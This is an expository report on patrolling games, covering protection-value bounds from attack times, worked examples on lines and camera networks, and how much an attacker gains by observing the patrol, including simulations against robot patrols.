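# Patrolling and pursuit games: how attack time makes them hard to solve, and what large-scale solvers exploit

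## What is a patrolling game, and how is a patrol scored?

A patrolling game is a mathematical model of a guard who has more places to protect than he can watch at once. The defender moves around a network of places, and the attacker chooses one of the places that matter, called targets, and starts an attack there. The attack succeeds unless the defender visits the target within a set period, called the attack time. *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011) gives the examples of museum guards, police in a city with many jewellery shops, air marshals on an airline network, and inspectors in a container yard. Roboticists study the same problem for machines that circle a fence or roam a building.

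If attacks succeeded instantly, the defender could stop only those that started where he stood, so his route would matter little. If they took all day, any round trip of the targets would stop them. Between these extremes, one moving guard can protect as much as several stationary ones. How much he can protect depends on the map, his route and what the attacker can see.

### Neighbouring games and a short history

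In a static security game, the defender assigns guards to places, and an attacker who hits an unguarded place wins. Nobody moves, so attack time doesn't affect the outcome. The best-known example is checkpoint placement at Los Angeles International Airport, which Pita and colleagues described in 2008.

In a pursuit game, the attacker travels across the map, and the defender must move to intercept him before he reaches a target or an exit. A patrolling game leaves out the attacker's journey and has him appear at the target. This simplification fits some cases well. In *Patrolling security games*, Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012) give the example of patrols that can detect an intruder only when he is standing still. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) gives another, a trusted insider whose presence raises no concern until he begins the attack.

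One ancestor of patrolling games is the search game, in which a searcher tries to find a hider on a map as fast as possible. Alpern and his co-authors built directly on the theory of search games, and trace related games of attack and defence back to Morse and Kimball's military work of 1950. Another ancestor is police planning. Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, date the study of patrols to the 1970s, when researchers worked out how to spread police cars over a city or a highway. Those models took the crime rate of each place as given, so they could not represent a burglar who notices the patrol pattern and adjusts to it.

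Around 2008 roboticists and computer scientists began to model a burglar who adjusts to the patrol. In the model of Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka, a team of robots circles a closed fence, each turning back at random with some probability, while an intruder watches and then chooses the weakest spot. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2009) extended the idea to networks of any shape in *A Formal Framework for Mobile Robot Patrolling in Arbitrary Environments with Adversaries*. They also found a flaw in an earlier model, in which the robot picked a whole route and the intruder picked a place. An intruder who watches the robot set off before choosing when to attack does better than that model allowed.

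Alpern and his co-authors studied the same situation in operations research. In their game, the attacker chooses where and when to attack without seeing the defender. *Continuous Patrolling Games*, by Alpern, Bui and colleagues, contrasts this zero-sum tradition with the earlier one, in which the defender moves first and the attacker reacts. The two traditions use different terms for the same things and often assume different attackers, so a result from one needs checking before it is applied to the other.

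### The model

The map is a network of locations and links, and each link takes a whole number of time units to travel. Some locations are targets. Others, such as corridor junctions, matter only because the defender has to pass through them. Each target has its own attack time and may have its own cost, the amount the defender loses if an attack there succeeds. *Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021) used this format to model a network of Montreal cash machines with 18 targets. Earlier algorithms allowed only links of length one, so a long street became a chain of artificial stops and the network soon grew too large to handle.

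The defender catches an attack if he reaches the target within the attack time, measured from the start of the attack. Arriving exactly when that time runs out still counts. In the basic model a visit always reveals the attack, but in some versions it does so only with a certain probability.

The standard attacker in this literature knows the defender's strategy, including its probabilities, sees every move, and can wait as long as he likes. His only limit is that he cannot predict the outcome of a random choice before the defender makes it. He is called an observing attacker here. The results differ a good deal for an unobserving attacker, who may know the strategy but never sees where the defender is. Klaška and his co-authors justify the observing attacker as a worst case, because if nobody knows what the attacker can do, a guarantee should hold against the most capable one.

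Two further conventions simplify the analysis. The attacker strikes at most once, which loses no generality as long as attacks come one at a time and the defender spends no time dealing with them. He also strikes just as the defender leaves a location, because he already sees which link the defender has taken. Waiting until the defender arrived somewhere would only let the defender get closer before the attack began. Brázdil, Hliněný and colleagues (2015) stress in *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* that the attacker may therefore strike the target the defender has just left, while the defender is still travelling.

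### Two patrols on a line

The smallest interesting case has three locations in a row, A–X–B, and each link takes one time unit to travel. A and B are targets with attack time 4, and X is not a target. Kůr, Musil and Řehák (2025) use this case to show how much two similar-looking patrols can differ in *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games*.

The first patrol repeats the cycle A, X, B, X. The second also returns to X from either end, but at X the defender flips a coin to choose between A and B. If the attacker targets A, the defender can be making any of four moves when the attack starts, and the table shows the result for each. By symmetry, the same holds for B.

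| The attack on A starts as the defender | Back and forth: he reaches A after | Coin flip: chance that he reaches A within 4 |
|---|---|---|
| leaves A for X | 4 units | 3/4 |
| leaves X for B | 3 units | 1/2 |
| leaves B for X | 2 units | 3/4 |
| leaves X for A | 1 unit | 1 |

Against the back-and-forth patrol, the attacker does best to strike the instant the defender leaves A, because that gives him the most time before the defender returns. But the defender returns after exactly 4 units, just in time to catch him. The patrol therefore catches every attack, even though the attacker knows the route. If the attack took only 3 units, the same patrol would not guarantee catching any attack.

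Against the coin flip, the attacker does best to wait at A and attack when he sees the defender leave X towards B. The defender needs one unit to reach B and another to return to X. He then arrives at A after 3 units, in time, if the coin sends him there, but after 5 units at the earliest, too late, if it sends him back to B. So the attacker succeeds half the time. An attacker who picked one of the four moments at random would succeed only a quarter of the time, because the four are equally frequent and the chances of catching him in the last column average 3/4.

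A biased coin does not help the defender. If he goes from X to A with probability *p*, he catches the best-timed attack on A with probability *p* and the best-timed attack on B with probability 1 − *p*. The attacker chooses the target with the lower probability of capture, which is at most 1/2.

The coin-flipping defender does poorly because he ignores where he has just been when he reaches X. His patrol is a positional strategy, meaning that he chooses his next move, possibly at random, based only on his current location. Going back and forth between A and B is not positional, because at X the defender must know which end he came from. One bit of memory is enough to record this. A patrol that uses the current location and a memory value from a finite set is a finite-memory strategy (some papers write "regular strategy").

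### Commitment, best responses and the value of a game

A mixed strategy is a plan that includes random choices, such as the coin flip at X. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other player. For example, striking A as the defender sets off for B is a best response to the coin flip. In a zero-sum game, whatever one player gains the other loses. The game on the line is zero-sum, so if a patrol catches half the attacks, the other half succeed. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the solution in which the defender commits to a strategy first and the attacker responds as well as he can. A museum needs this kind of solution when it fixes the odds for its rounds knowing that a thief may watch for weeks before he picks his night.

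Committing first can be an advantage. Conitzer (2016) illustrates this in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* with a small game that is not zero-sum. The first player chooses Up or Down, and the second chooses Left or Right. If the first player chooses Up, she gets 1 against Left and 3 against Right. If she chooses Down, she gets 0 against Left and 2 against Right, so Up is always better for her by one. The second player's best response is Left to Up and Right to Down. If they move at the same time, she plays Up, he plays Left and she gets 1. If she can commit to Down and he knows it, he plays Right and she gets 2. She does better still by committing to a random choice that plays Down 51 per cent of the time, because he still prefers Right and she gets 2.49 on average.

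Her gain comes from steering an opponent whose interests partly agree with hers. In a zero-sum game there is nothing to steer. The attacker's best response to any patrol is by definition the response that is worst for the defender. So a defender who commits first looks for the patrol whose worst case is best:

value = max over patrols σ of min over attack plans *a* of P(σ, *a*),

where P(σ, *a*) is the probability that patrol σ catches attack plan *a*. This is the defender's maximin strategy, and the Stackelberg solution coincides with it. Von Neumann's minimax theorem adds that the attacker, by mixing his own plans, can hold the defender to the same number even if he has to choose without knowing σ. Committing therefore gains the defender nothing, and hiding the strategy would gain him nothing either.

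A static version of the line shows both halves of the theorem. Suppose the guard must stay at A or B permanently. If he chooses by flipping a fair coin, he guarantees 1/2 at each target, and if the attacker does the same, the guard can get no more than 1/2. With an attack time of 4, letting the guard walk raises the value from 1/2 to 1.

The theorem covers an attacker who knows the defender's strategy but doesn't see the defender's moves. He can make plans such as "strike A at time 17". An attacker who sees the moves can also make plans such as "strike A when the defender leaves X for B". These extra plans make it a different game, which may have a lower value for the defender.

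The equivalence also requires the defender and the attacker to agree on what the targets are worth. Brázdil and his co-authors note that otherwise the game is not zero-sum and their results no longer apply. A penalty for being caught also weakens the equivalence slightly, since the attacker would then rather stay away than be caught, while the defender is equally happy with both. Basilico and colleagues (2012) handle this by solving the zero-sum game first and then checking whether the attacker would do better not to attack.

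The models assume an attack will happen, although real attacks are rare, because Alpern and his co-authors say a patrol otherwise has no point. They add that the defender may only need to make an attack less attractive than one on another airport or museum, and that the patrolling game is the key to analysing this larger game of deterrence.

### One scale for different scores

Papers score patrols in different ways, which makes their numbers easy to misread. The rest of this report uses a common scale, the protection value. A patrol's protection value is the probability that it catches an attack by the best attacker. It runs from 0 to 1 when all targets are equally valuable. Going back and forth on the line has protection value 1, and the coin-flip patrol has 1/2. The value of the game is the highest protection value that any patrol can reach.

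Alpern et al. and Brázdil et al. use this scale and count it as a success for the defender if the attacker never strikes. Kůr et al. score expected damage, which the defender wants to keep low, so their figures for the two patrols on the line are 0 and 0.5. If every target has cost 1, protection is one minus damage. Klaška et al. subtract the expected loss from the largest target cost. If every cost is 1, this is again the probability of catching the attack. If costs differ, the result is an amount of value, and dividing it by the largest cost gives a score from 0 to 1 that is not a plain probability.

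The scores in Basilico et al. (2012) need more careful reading, because they give the defender the total value of all targets that survive, including those nobody attacked. On the line with two targets worth 1 each, the defender scores 2 if the attack is caught and 1 if it succeeds. The back-and-forth patrol therefore scores 2 and the coin-flip patrol 1.5. By that measure the coin flip is 75 per cent as good as the best patrol, although it lets through half of the well-timed attacks. With more targets, such a ratio makes a weak patrol look even better, since only one target is ever at stake.

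Mellor and his co-authors score patrols without a protection value. They study attacks that never finish, such as a hidden listening device that does harm until somebody finds it. Because these attacks have no deadline, there is no probability of finding them in time, so the defender minimises the expected time to discovery instead.

### What "hard" means

Later sections use terms from complexity theory to describe how hard it is to compute good patrols. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Computer scientists treat such algorithms as fast. The usual alternative is exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ. At *n* = 50, *n*³ is 125,000, while 2ⁿ is about a million billion.

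A problem is in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. For example, finding a round trip through a network that visits every location exactly once may take very long, but checking a proposed trip is easy. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has proved that such algorithms cannot exist, but most researchers expect that they don't. This is the open P versus NP question, which Fortnow (2009), in *The Status of the P versus NP Problem*, describes as whether every problem whose solutions can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently.

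Deciding whether a network allows a patrol with protection value 1 is PSPACE-complete. This makes it one of the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP, and its hardest problems may not even have a short solution to check.

The hardness results for patrols still stand after OpenAI's refutation of the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026. The hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete logic puzzle, needs time exponential in the number of variables. The new algorithm, described in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), takes less than exponential time but still far more than polynomial time, and NP-hardness depends on P versus NP. Nothing has changed in practice yet either. Szeider (2026) calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation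 of ETH* that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input that fits into a computer's memory.

Conitzer recalls that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds a maximin strategy for a zero-sum game in polynomial time. That time is polynomial in the size of the payoff table, which has a row for every pure strategy of the defender. In a patrolling game, a pure strategy is an entire route. On a map where every location has three exits, a patrol of 20 moves has about 3.5 billion possible routes.

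## How does attack time limit the protection a patrol can give?

One limit on the best patrol can be calculated from the attack times alone, without searching through routes. A short attack time forces the defender to return often, and he can be in only one place at a time.

### Counting visits

Suppose that every move takes one time unit and that a patrol has protection value *v*, meaning it catches any attack with probability at least *v*. An attacker could decide in advance to strike a target with attack time *d* at any given moment. The defender catches him only by visiting the target during the next *d* time units, so the probability of a visit in any such stretch must be at least *v*. The average number of visits in a stretch is at least the probability of a visit, so it is also at least *v*. Over a long patrol, the defender must therefore visit the target at an average rate of at least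 *v*/*d* per time unit.

He makes at most one visit per time unit, so the rates for all *n* targets add up to at most 1:

*v*/*d*₁ + *v*/*d*₂ + … + *v*/*d*ₙ ≤ 1, and so *v* ≤ 1 / (1/*d*₁ + 1/*d*₂ + … + 1/*d*ₙ).

Brázdil and colleagues (2015) proved this bound for every network. The attacker in their proof needs to know the time but does not need to see the defender, so the bound also holds for attackers who cannot observe the patrol. If all *n* targets have the same attack time *d*, the bound is *d*/*n*. Alpern and colleagues had already derived *d*/*n* by having the attacker pick a target at random, since the defender can visit at most *d* of the *n* targets before the attack ends.

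The bound also sets a minimum number of defenders. A team of *k* defenders makes at most *k* visits per time unit, so a protection value of *v* takes at least *v* × (1/*d*₁ + … + 1/*d*ₙ) defenders. With 1,000 targets of attack time 50, the sum is 20, so one defender can guarantee at most 5 per cent protection, and guaranteeing 90 per cent takes at least 18 defenders. *Synthesizing Efficient Solutions for Patrolling Problems in the Internet Environment* (Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák, 2018) extends the bound to teams, targets of unequal value and defenders who sometimes overlook an attack.

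### Short, middling and long attacks

A fully connected network, where the defender can move between any two targets in one time unit, is the simplest setting for seeing how close a patrol can come to the bound. Brázdil and his co-authors give the example of a guard with a single screen who switches between cameras, each of which shows a door. The attacker sees which camera is on the screen. Because switching is instant, the attacker learns the guard's next choice only when the picture changes.

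Suppose ten doors all take equally long to break open. The table compares the best patrol with a guard who picks one of the ten cameras at random at every step.

| Attack time | Random pick at every step | Best patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

With an attack time of 1, the guard has to pick the right camera at the next switch, and he can't do better than one chance in ten. With an attack time of 10, he can go through the cameras in a fixed order and catch every attack, even if the attacker knows the order. The same is true on any network with a tour that visits all *n* targets in *n* moves, if the attack time is at least *n*. Without such a tour, an attack time of *n* is not enough, because the defender would have to visit all *n* targets in every stretch of *n* moves, and he could do that only by repeating them in the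 same order, which would be a tour. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) notes that he can catch every attack if some closed route through all locations is no longer than the attack time. On the line A–X–B that route takes four moves, so going back and forth catches every attack when the attack time is 4.

Between these extremes, a fixed order fails against an attacker who knows it. If the attack time is 5, the guard sees at most five of the ten doors in five steps, so the attacker can always succeed by picking a door that will go unwatched for the next five steps. The guard has to randomise, but if he picks a camera at random at every step, he often repeats one he has just checked, and the loss from these repeats grows with the attack time. He does better to sort the cameras into five pairs, go through the pairs in a fixed order and toss a coin within each pair. Each door then has a 1/2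 chance of being checked in any five consecutive steps, which matches the bound of 5/10.

When attack times differ, the bound no longer limits the defender if the sum of 1/*d* is 1 or less. Full protection then depends on whether some fixed order visits every target often enough. This is the pinwheel scheduling problem, in which a worker does one task a day and must repeat each task within a set number of days. *Proof of the Density Threshold Conjecture for Pinwheel Scheduling* (Kawamura, 2024) gives an example that corresponds to attack times of 3, 4, 5 and 8. With the targets numbered 1 to 4 in that order, the defender can repeat the sequence 1, 2, 3, 1, 4, 2, 1, 3 forever and always arrive in time.

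Full protection is not always possible, even when the reciprocals of the attack times sum to at most 1. With three targets whose attack times are 2, 3 and 100, the sum is only about 0.84. But whenever the defender visits the third target, he has to visit the first one just before and just after it, so he leaves the second target unvisited for three steps in a row, and an attack there during those steps succeeds. The same happens however long the third attack takes. Kawamura proved that full protection is always possible if the sum is at most 5/6, and this example shows that no higher threshold works in general. If every attack time is at least 4, the threshold rises to 17/20, as Fujiwara, Gutowski and colleagues (2026) proved with the help of a computer. Above the threshold, whether full protection is possible depends on the particular attack times, and deciding this is NP-hard.

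### Three targets and the golden ratio

A patrol can fall short of the bound even with only three cameras, A, B and C, and attack time 2, where the bound is 2/3. If the guard picks a camera at random at every step, he finds an attack at the first step with probability 1/3. If he misses it, he finds it at the second step with probability 1/3. His total probability of finding it is 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. This is 1/9 below the bound because he looks at the attacked camera twice with probability 1/9, and the second look adds nothing.

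The guard can avoid wasting looks by never showing the same camera twice in a row and choosing evenly between the other two. This catches an attacker who can't see the screen with probability 2/3. Against one who can, it is worse than picking at random, as Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák point out. This attacker strikes the door that was just on the screen, which the guard will not show at the next step and will show at the step after that with probability 1/2.

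The best patrol depends on whether the time step is odd or even, not on which camera was on last. At odd steps the guard picks A with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*. At even steps he picks B with probability *p* and C with probability 1 − *p*. Any two consecutive steps include one odd and one even step, so an attack on A or B fails with probability *p*. An attack on C succeeds only if the guard skips C twice in a row, which happens with probability *p*², so it fails with probability 1 − *p*².

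A higher *p* protects A and B better and C worse, so the weakest door is as safe as possible when all three are equally safe:

*p* = 1 − *p*², which gives *p* = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

This is the golden ratio minus one. Brázdil and colleagues (2015) state that no patrol does better, and the later paper adds that the proof is non-trivial and specific to this case. So even a game with three targets and whole-number attack times can have an irrational value, which a method that uses only fractions cannot compute exactly.

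The patrol still falls short of 2/3 because the guard sometimes wastes a look on C. In two steps he looks there 0.76 times on average, but he looks twice with probability 0.15, so the probability that he looks at least once is 0.62.

The same device helps when no fixed order protects every target. For attack times 2, 3 and 100, the defender can alternate between the first two targets and switch to the third with a small probability at each step. If he keeps to the alternation with probability *p* at each step, he protects the first two targets with probability at least *p* and the third with probability 1 − *p*¹⁰⁰. These are equal at about 0.967, so he can stop an attack on any target with roughly that probability.

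### Five targets with two attack times

In the second example from Brázdil and his co-authors, doors A and B have attack time *d* = 2, and doors C, D and E have *d* = 3. The sum of 1/*d* over the five doors is 2/2 + 3/3 = 2, so the bound is 1/2.

If the guard picks one of the five cameras uniformly at random at every step, he protects A and B with probability 1 − (4/5)² = 9/25, or 0.36. The doors that take longer to attack are protected with probability 0.49, so the attacker strikes A or B. The guard can do better by looking at A and B more often, but as long as he draws afresh at every step with the same odds, he can't raise the protection of the least protected door above about 0.43.

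The best patrol runs two loops side by side, one through A and B and one through C, D and E. At every step the guard tosses a fair coin to decide which loop's camera to show. Both loops advance at every step, whichever one he shows, so the pair of cameras he chooses between repeats every six steps.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B | A | B | A | B |
| Tails | C | D | E | C | D | E |

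An attack lasts two steps on A and three on C, and the attacked location is due at exactly one of those steps. The coin for that step has not been flipped when the attacker decides to attack, so whatever the attacker has seen, the attack fails with probability 1/2. This meets the bound, so the patrol is optimal. The guard needs a clock to follow it, because no rule based only on the most recent locations, however many it uses, does as well.

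Visit counting also works when targets differ in value. Brázdil, Kučera and Řehák give an example with two defenders and six targets, all with attack time 2. Two targets are worth 6, two are worth 3 and two are worth 2. To keep the attacker's expected gain to at most *L* everywhere, the defenders must protect each target worth 6 with probability at least 1 − *L*/6, each worth 3 with at least 1 − *L*/3 and each worth 2 with at least 1 − *L*/2. These minimums add up to 6 − 2*L* visits in every two steps. Two defenders make four visits in that time, so *L* is at least 1. They can achieve *L* = 1 by protecting the targets worth 6, 3 and 2 with probabilities 5/6, 2/3 and 1/2.

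### When can a patrol reach the bound?

On a fully connected network, the defender can reach the bound if, for every attack time *k* that occurs, the number of targets with that attack time is divisible by *k*. He gives each target a fixed place in a cycle as long as its attack time, with the same number of targets in each place. In the five-camera example, two targets share a cycle of length 2 and three share a cycle of length 3. Three targets with attack time 2 would not meet the condition, because 3 is not divisible by 2.

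Brázdil and his co-authors show why a patrol cannot reach the bound when the number of targets is not a multiple of the attack time. A patrol that reaches the bound wastes no visits, so it never returns to a target before the attack time has passed. It also protects every target equally, whatever the attacker has seen. Together, these conditions mean that the defender can return to a target only after a multiple of the attack time. With three targets and attack time 2, each target would be visited only on odd steps or only on even steps. To reach 2/3, the defender would have to visit each target with probability 2/3 on each step assigned to it. The probabilities on any step must add up to 1, but one target on the odd steps would give only 2/3, and two would give 4/3.

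If all targets have the same attack time, and there are at least as many targets as time units in that attack time, then by this argument divisibility is necessary as well as sufficient. It is not always necessary when attack times are mixed, as in Kawamura's example with attack times 2, 4, 8 and 8. The number of targets with each attack time isn't divisible by that time, but 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1, and repeating the fixed order 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4 catches every attack.

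The loss from a remainder shrinks quickly as the number of targets grows. With three targets of attack time 2, the defender achieves 0.618 against a bound of 0.667. With five, he can split four of them into two pairs and treat the fifth like camera C above, which achieves 0.390 against a bound of 0.400. Decomposition algorithms for fully connected networks build on this kind of split.

### Why sparse networks fall below it

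The bound does not account for the defender's travel between targets. This doesn't matter on a fully connected network, where he can always reach the next target on schedule. Removing links can lower the value of the game a great deal. Alpern and colleagues show that adding a link never lowers it, since the defender need not use the new link.

The line A–X–B is an extreme case. As before, the attacker on the line sees which way the defender turns at X.

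| Attack time at A and B | Bound from counting visits | Best protection value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

With an attack time of 1 or 2, the attacker waits until the defender leaves X for B and then strikes A, which the defender cannot reach in fewer than three moves. With an attack time of 3, the attacker strikes as the defender leaves A for X. In three moves the defender can return to A or go on to B, but not both, so one of the two targets has a protection of at most 1/2. The coin-flip patrol achieves 1/2. With an attack time of 4, going back and forth fully protects both targets. One time unit can thus make the difference between no protection and half, or between half and full, so misjudging the attack time even slightly can badly weaken a patrol.

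For an attack time of 2, *Periodic Patrols on the Line and Other Networks* (2017) gives a simple limit that takes the map into account. The attacker picks at random among locations, no two of which are directly linked. The defender can visit at most one of them in two consecutive time units, so the value is at most 1 divided by their number. Suppose a central hall opens onto nine rooms with no doors between them. Counting visits to the ten locations gives a bound of 2/10, but an attacker who picks at random among the nine rooms holds the defender to 1/9.

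A network doesn't need every link to reach the bound. With six targets and an attack time of 3, for example, the best patrol sorts the targets into three pairs and visits the pairs in a fixed order, moving only from a target to one of the two in the next pair. That uses 12 of the 30 possible one-way links. Brázdil and his co-authors prove that the defender can achieve 1/2 on a network of six such targets only if it contains this pattern of links. Checking a network for the pattern is easy if all attack times are 2, but NP-complete if they all equal 3 or any larger fixed number.

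## How much does it matter what the attacker can see?

On the same map, with the same attack time, the best possible protection can drop from 1/2 to 0 when the attacker can see the defender. The two main research traditions study opposite extremes. The attacker does not observe the defender in the operations-research game of Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, but does in the Stackelberg models of computer science and robotics.

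### One line, two attackers

On the earlier line A–X–B with attack time 2, the defender can go back and forth, starting at a secretly chosen random step of his four-step cycle. He visits A once every four steps, and an attack on A lasts two steps, so he has a 1/2 chance of catching an attacker who cannot observe him. No patrol does better, because the attacker can toss a coin between A and B and attack at a fixed time, and the defender can visit only one of the two ends in two consecutive steps.

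The value is still 0 against an observing attacker, because he strikes A when the defender leaves X for B. The random starting point doesn't help, because the attacker learns it by looking at the defender once.

| Attack time at A and B | Best protection if the attacker sees nothing | Best protection if he sees every move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

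With attack time 1, the defender catches an unobserving attacker with probability 1/2 by tossing a coin once to choose A or B and staying there all day. With attack time 3, going back and forth from a random starting point raises the probability to 3/4. The defender can't do better if the attacker chooses at random between A and B and between two consecutive starting times, because no route catches more than three of these four attacks.

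If the attacker cannot observe the defender, the defender needs to make only one random choice, before he sets off, but if the attacker can, he has to keep making new ones. For example, on a ring of ten rooms with attack time 9, a defender who circles forever from a random starting room catches nine out of ten attacks by someone who cannot see him, but none by someone who attacks a room as soon as the defender leaves it.

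Seeing the defender doesn't always help the attacker this much. For the ten doors with attack time 5, the best protection is 1/2 whether or not the attacker can see the defender. With three cameras and attack time 2, being watched lowers the best protection only from 0.667 to 0.618. The defender on the line loses more because once he has turned towards B, he can't reach A in time, whatever the result of his later coin tosses.

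### A patroller in uniform

Many real attackers can see part of a patrol but not all of it. In the 1970s, New York put a uniformed policeman on every subway train, and at first he walked back and forth through its ten cars. A mugger in an end car could not see the whole train, but he could see the policeman leave. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* notes that the policeman would then be gone for 17 periods.

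In the game developed from this example, the attacker goes to his chosen location early and sees the defender only when both are there. He decides how many periods to wait after the defender leaves, and starts counting again if the defender returns. The defender is limited to positional strategies, which use no memory. An attack's length includes the period in which it starts, when the attacker already knows that the defender is away, so an attack of two periods leaves the defender one move to get there.

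On the line A–X–B, the best memoryless defender always turns back at the ends. At X he goes to A with probability 0.29, goes to B with probability 0.29 and stays put with probability 0.41. For an attacker waiting at A, everything depends on when he starts:

- In the first period after the defender leaves A, the defender is certainly at X, and he returns at the next move with probability 0.29.
- In the second period, if he hasn't returned, he is at X with probability 0.59 and otherwise at B. Only from X can he reach A in time, so he catches the attack with probability 0.59 × 0.29, or about 0.17.
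- By the third period he has probably come back to X from B, and the probability of catching the attack rises to 0.23.

The attacker therefore strikes in the second period, and the value of the game is 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. This lies between the 1/2 that the defender gets against an attacker who sees nothing and the 0 that he gets against one who sees everything. The value stays above zero because the defender sometimes pauses at X. If he never did, he would certainly be at B in the second period.

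For a hall with *n* rooms around it and an attack that takes two periods, *The Uniformed Patroller Game* gives the probability of catching the attacker under optimal play as (2*n* − 1) − 2√(*n*(*n* − 1)). For large *n* this is close to 1/(4*n*), about a quarter of the 1/*n* that a defender achieves when the attacker cannot see them. With nine rooms, the uniform lowers the probability from 0.111 to 0.029.

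Part of that loss comes from the defender's lack of memory. With three rooms, a memoryless defender in uniform catches 10 per cent of attacks. If he can remember whether he has just arrived in the hall or was already there one period ago, he catches about 14 per cent, because he can then pause twice in a row less often. An unseen defender would catch 33 per cent.

The paper argues that police still wear uniforms because they deter attacks. Its model leaves out deterrence, since the attacker in it always attacks.

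Visible patrollers can be as effective as invisible ones if the defender can make new random choices often enough. *Optimal Patrol of a Perimeter* (Lin, 2019) studies a base that sends patrollers around a closed perimeter, with a cap on the average number it sends per hour. Suppose an attack takes 10 minutes, the base can send one patroller every 20 minutes on average, and a passing patroller always notices an attack. If patrollers leave exactly every 20 minutes, an attacker who sees one go by has time to finish before the next. If the base instead tosses a coin every 10 minutes to decide whether to send one, every attack includes exactly one possible patrol, whenever it starts. The attacker cannot predict the coin toss, so he fails half the time. Invisible patrollers sent at the same average rate would do no better.

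Sending patrollers at completely random moments would also make them unpredictable, but it would catch only 39 per cent of attacks. Several patrollers would sometimes arrive during the same attack, leaving more attacks with none.

Lin's result depends on two features of the set-up. First, the base can decide separately each time whether to send anyone. A single defender on a network can't, because his next position depends on his current one. Second, the attacker chooses his time last. The cap applies only to the long-run average, so if the attacker had to commit first, the base could concentrate its patrollers in the period when an attack is likely and send none afterwards.

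### An attacker in a hurry

In the models so far, an attacker who observes the patrol can wait forever without penalty. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues find this implausible in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, because even a patient attacker would rather strike sooner than risk discovery while he waits. They multiply his gain by a discount factor for each step of delay. If the factor is 0.5, a success worth 1 now is worth 1/2 one step later.

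They prove that a defender who wrongly assumes a patient attacker can lose a lot as a result. In their example, coast guard boats protect New York Bay from a central base, and an attack takes one step. Only the two most valuable targets, each worth 1, matter to the proof, so the example works like the line A–X–B with the base at X. A patient attacker waits until the boat goes to one of these targets, then strikes the other, so he gains 1 whatever the defender does. A defender who assumes such an attacker therefore considers every patrol equally good, including one that never leaves the base.

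Now suppose the attacker's discount factor is really 0.5. If the boat stays at the base, he attacks at once and still gains 1. If the boat heads for A or B with equal probability, he expects to gain only 1/2, because an immediate attack meets the boat half the time, and waiting to see where the boat goes guarantees success but halves its value.

Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that the mistake can be arbitrarily bad, because the target values can be arbitrarily large. They state this for the ratio between the two outcomes, but in this example the ratio stays at two however large the values are. The absolute loss does grow, from 1/2 to 500 if each target is worth 1,000 instead of 1. The defender in this example could also have planned for an impatient attacker at no risk, since a patient attacker gains 1 against any patrol.

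### What attackers learn by watching robots

Real attackers must also work out the patrol strategy themselves, in limited time. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* measures how much they can learn from watching a team of robots. Its simulations cover four patrol strategies, three maps and teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots, with 50 hour-long recordings of each combination. In three strategies, the robots coordinate to keep every location recently visited. In the fourth, each robot picks a neighbouring location at random, avoiding only those that other robots have announced as their destinations.

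Five simulated attackers then ran against the recordings. Each had 5, 20 or 60 minutes to watch the patrol and complete one attack, which took 30, 90 or 180 seconds. The table gives the share of successful attacks, averaged over all patrol set-ups and attack times.

| Attacker | How he chooses | Success within 5 minutes | Success within 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random place and time | 53% | 52% |
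| Reflex | Strikes the first location he sees a robot leave | 37% | 38% |
| Statistical | Estimates success rates for each state of the patrol | 47% | 56% |
| Neural network | Learns to predict which attacks would succeed | 60% | 76% |
| Full knowledge | Knows every future move | 94% | 97% |

The neural network starts untrained in each run. At every moment it receives the time since each location's last visit, how near the robots are, and how fast they are approaching. Once the attack time has passed after a given moment, the attacker knows whether an attack launched then would have worked, and he adds the answer to the training data. He watches for at least half of the available time before attacking.

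The reflex attacker's tactic beats a defender who walks a fixed loop, but overall he succeeded less often than the random attacker. Under several of the strategies, robots often turned straight back to the location they had just left. Against the one coordinated strategy that avoided this, the reflex attacker succeeded 57 per cent of the time and the random attacker 42 per cent.

Unpredictable movement alone gave little protection. The random patrol let through 74 per cent of the neural network's attacks, more than any other strategy, because it left large areas unvisited for long periods. The best coordinated strategy let through 64 per cent. Larger teams lowered every attacker's success rate, but by different amounts. Going from 1 robot to 12 cut the random attacker's success from 82 to 25 per cent and the neural network's from 91 to 44 per cent, but the full-knowledge attacker still succeeded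 89 per cent of the time against 12 robots.

None of the five attackers quite matches the observing attacker in the theory. The full-knowledge attacker foresees even random choices, which nobody could do in reality, and the neural network has to guess the strategy from at most an hour of watching. The theoretical observer's best attack within an hour should therefore succeed between 76 and 97 per cent of the time on these patrols.

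The same paper includes a small test with three real robots that patrolled an office at random. With 20 minutes available and an attack time of 90 seconds, the neural network succeeded in 21 of the 25 recordings and the random attacker in 18. Both tests used recorded patrols and let the attackers see every robot's position at all times, which is more than a real intruder is likely to see.

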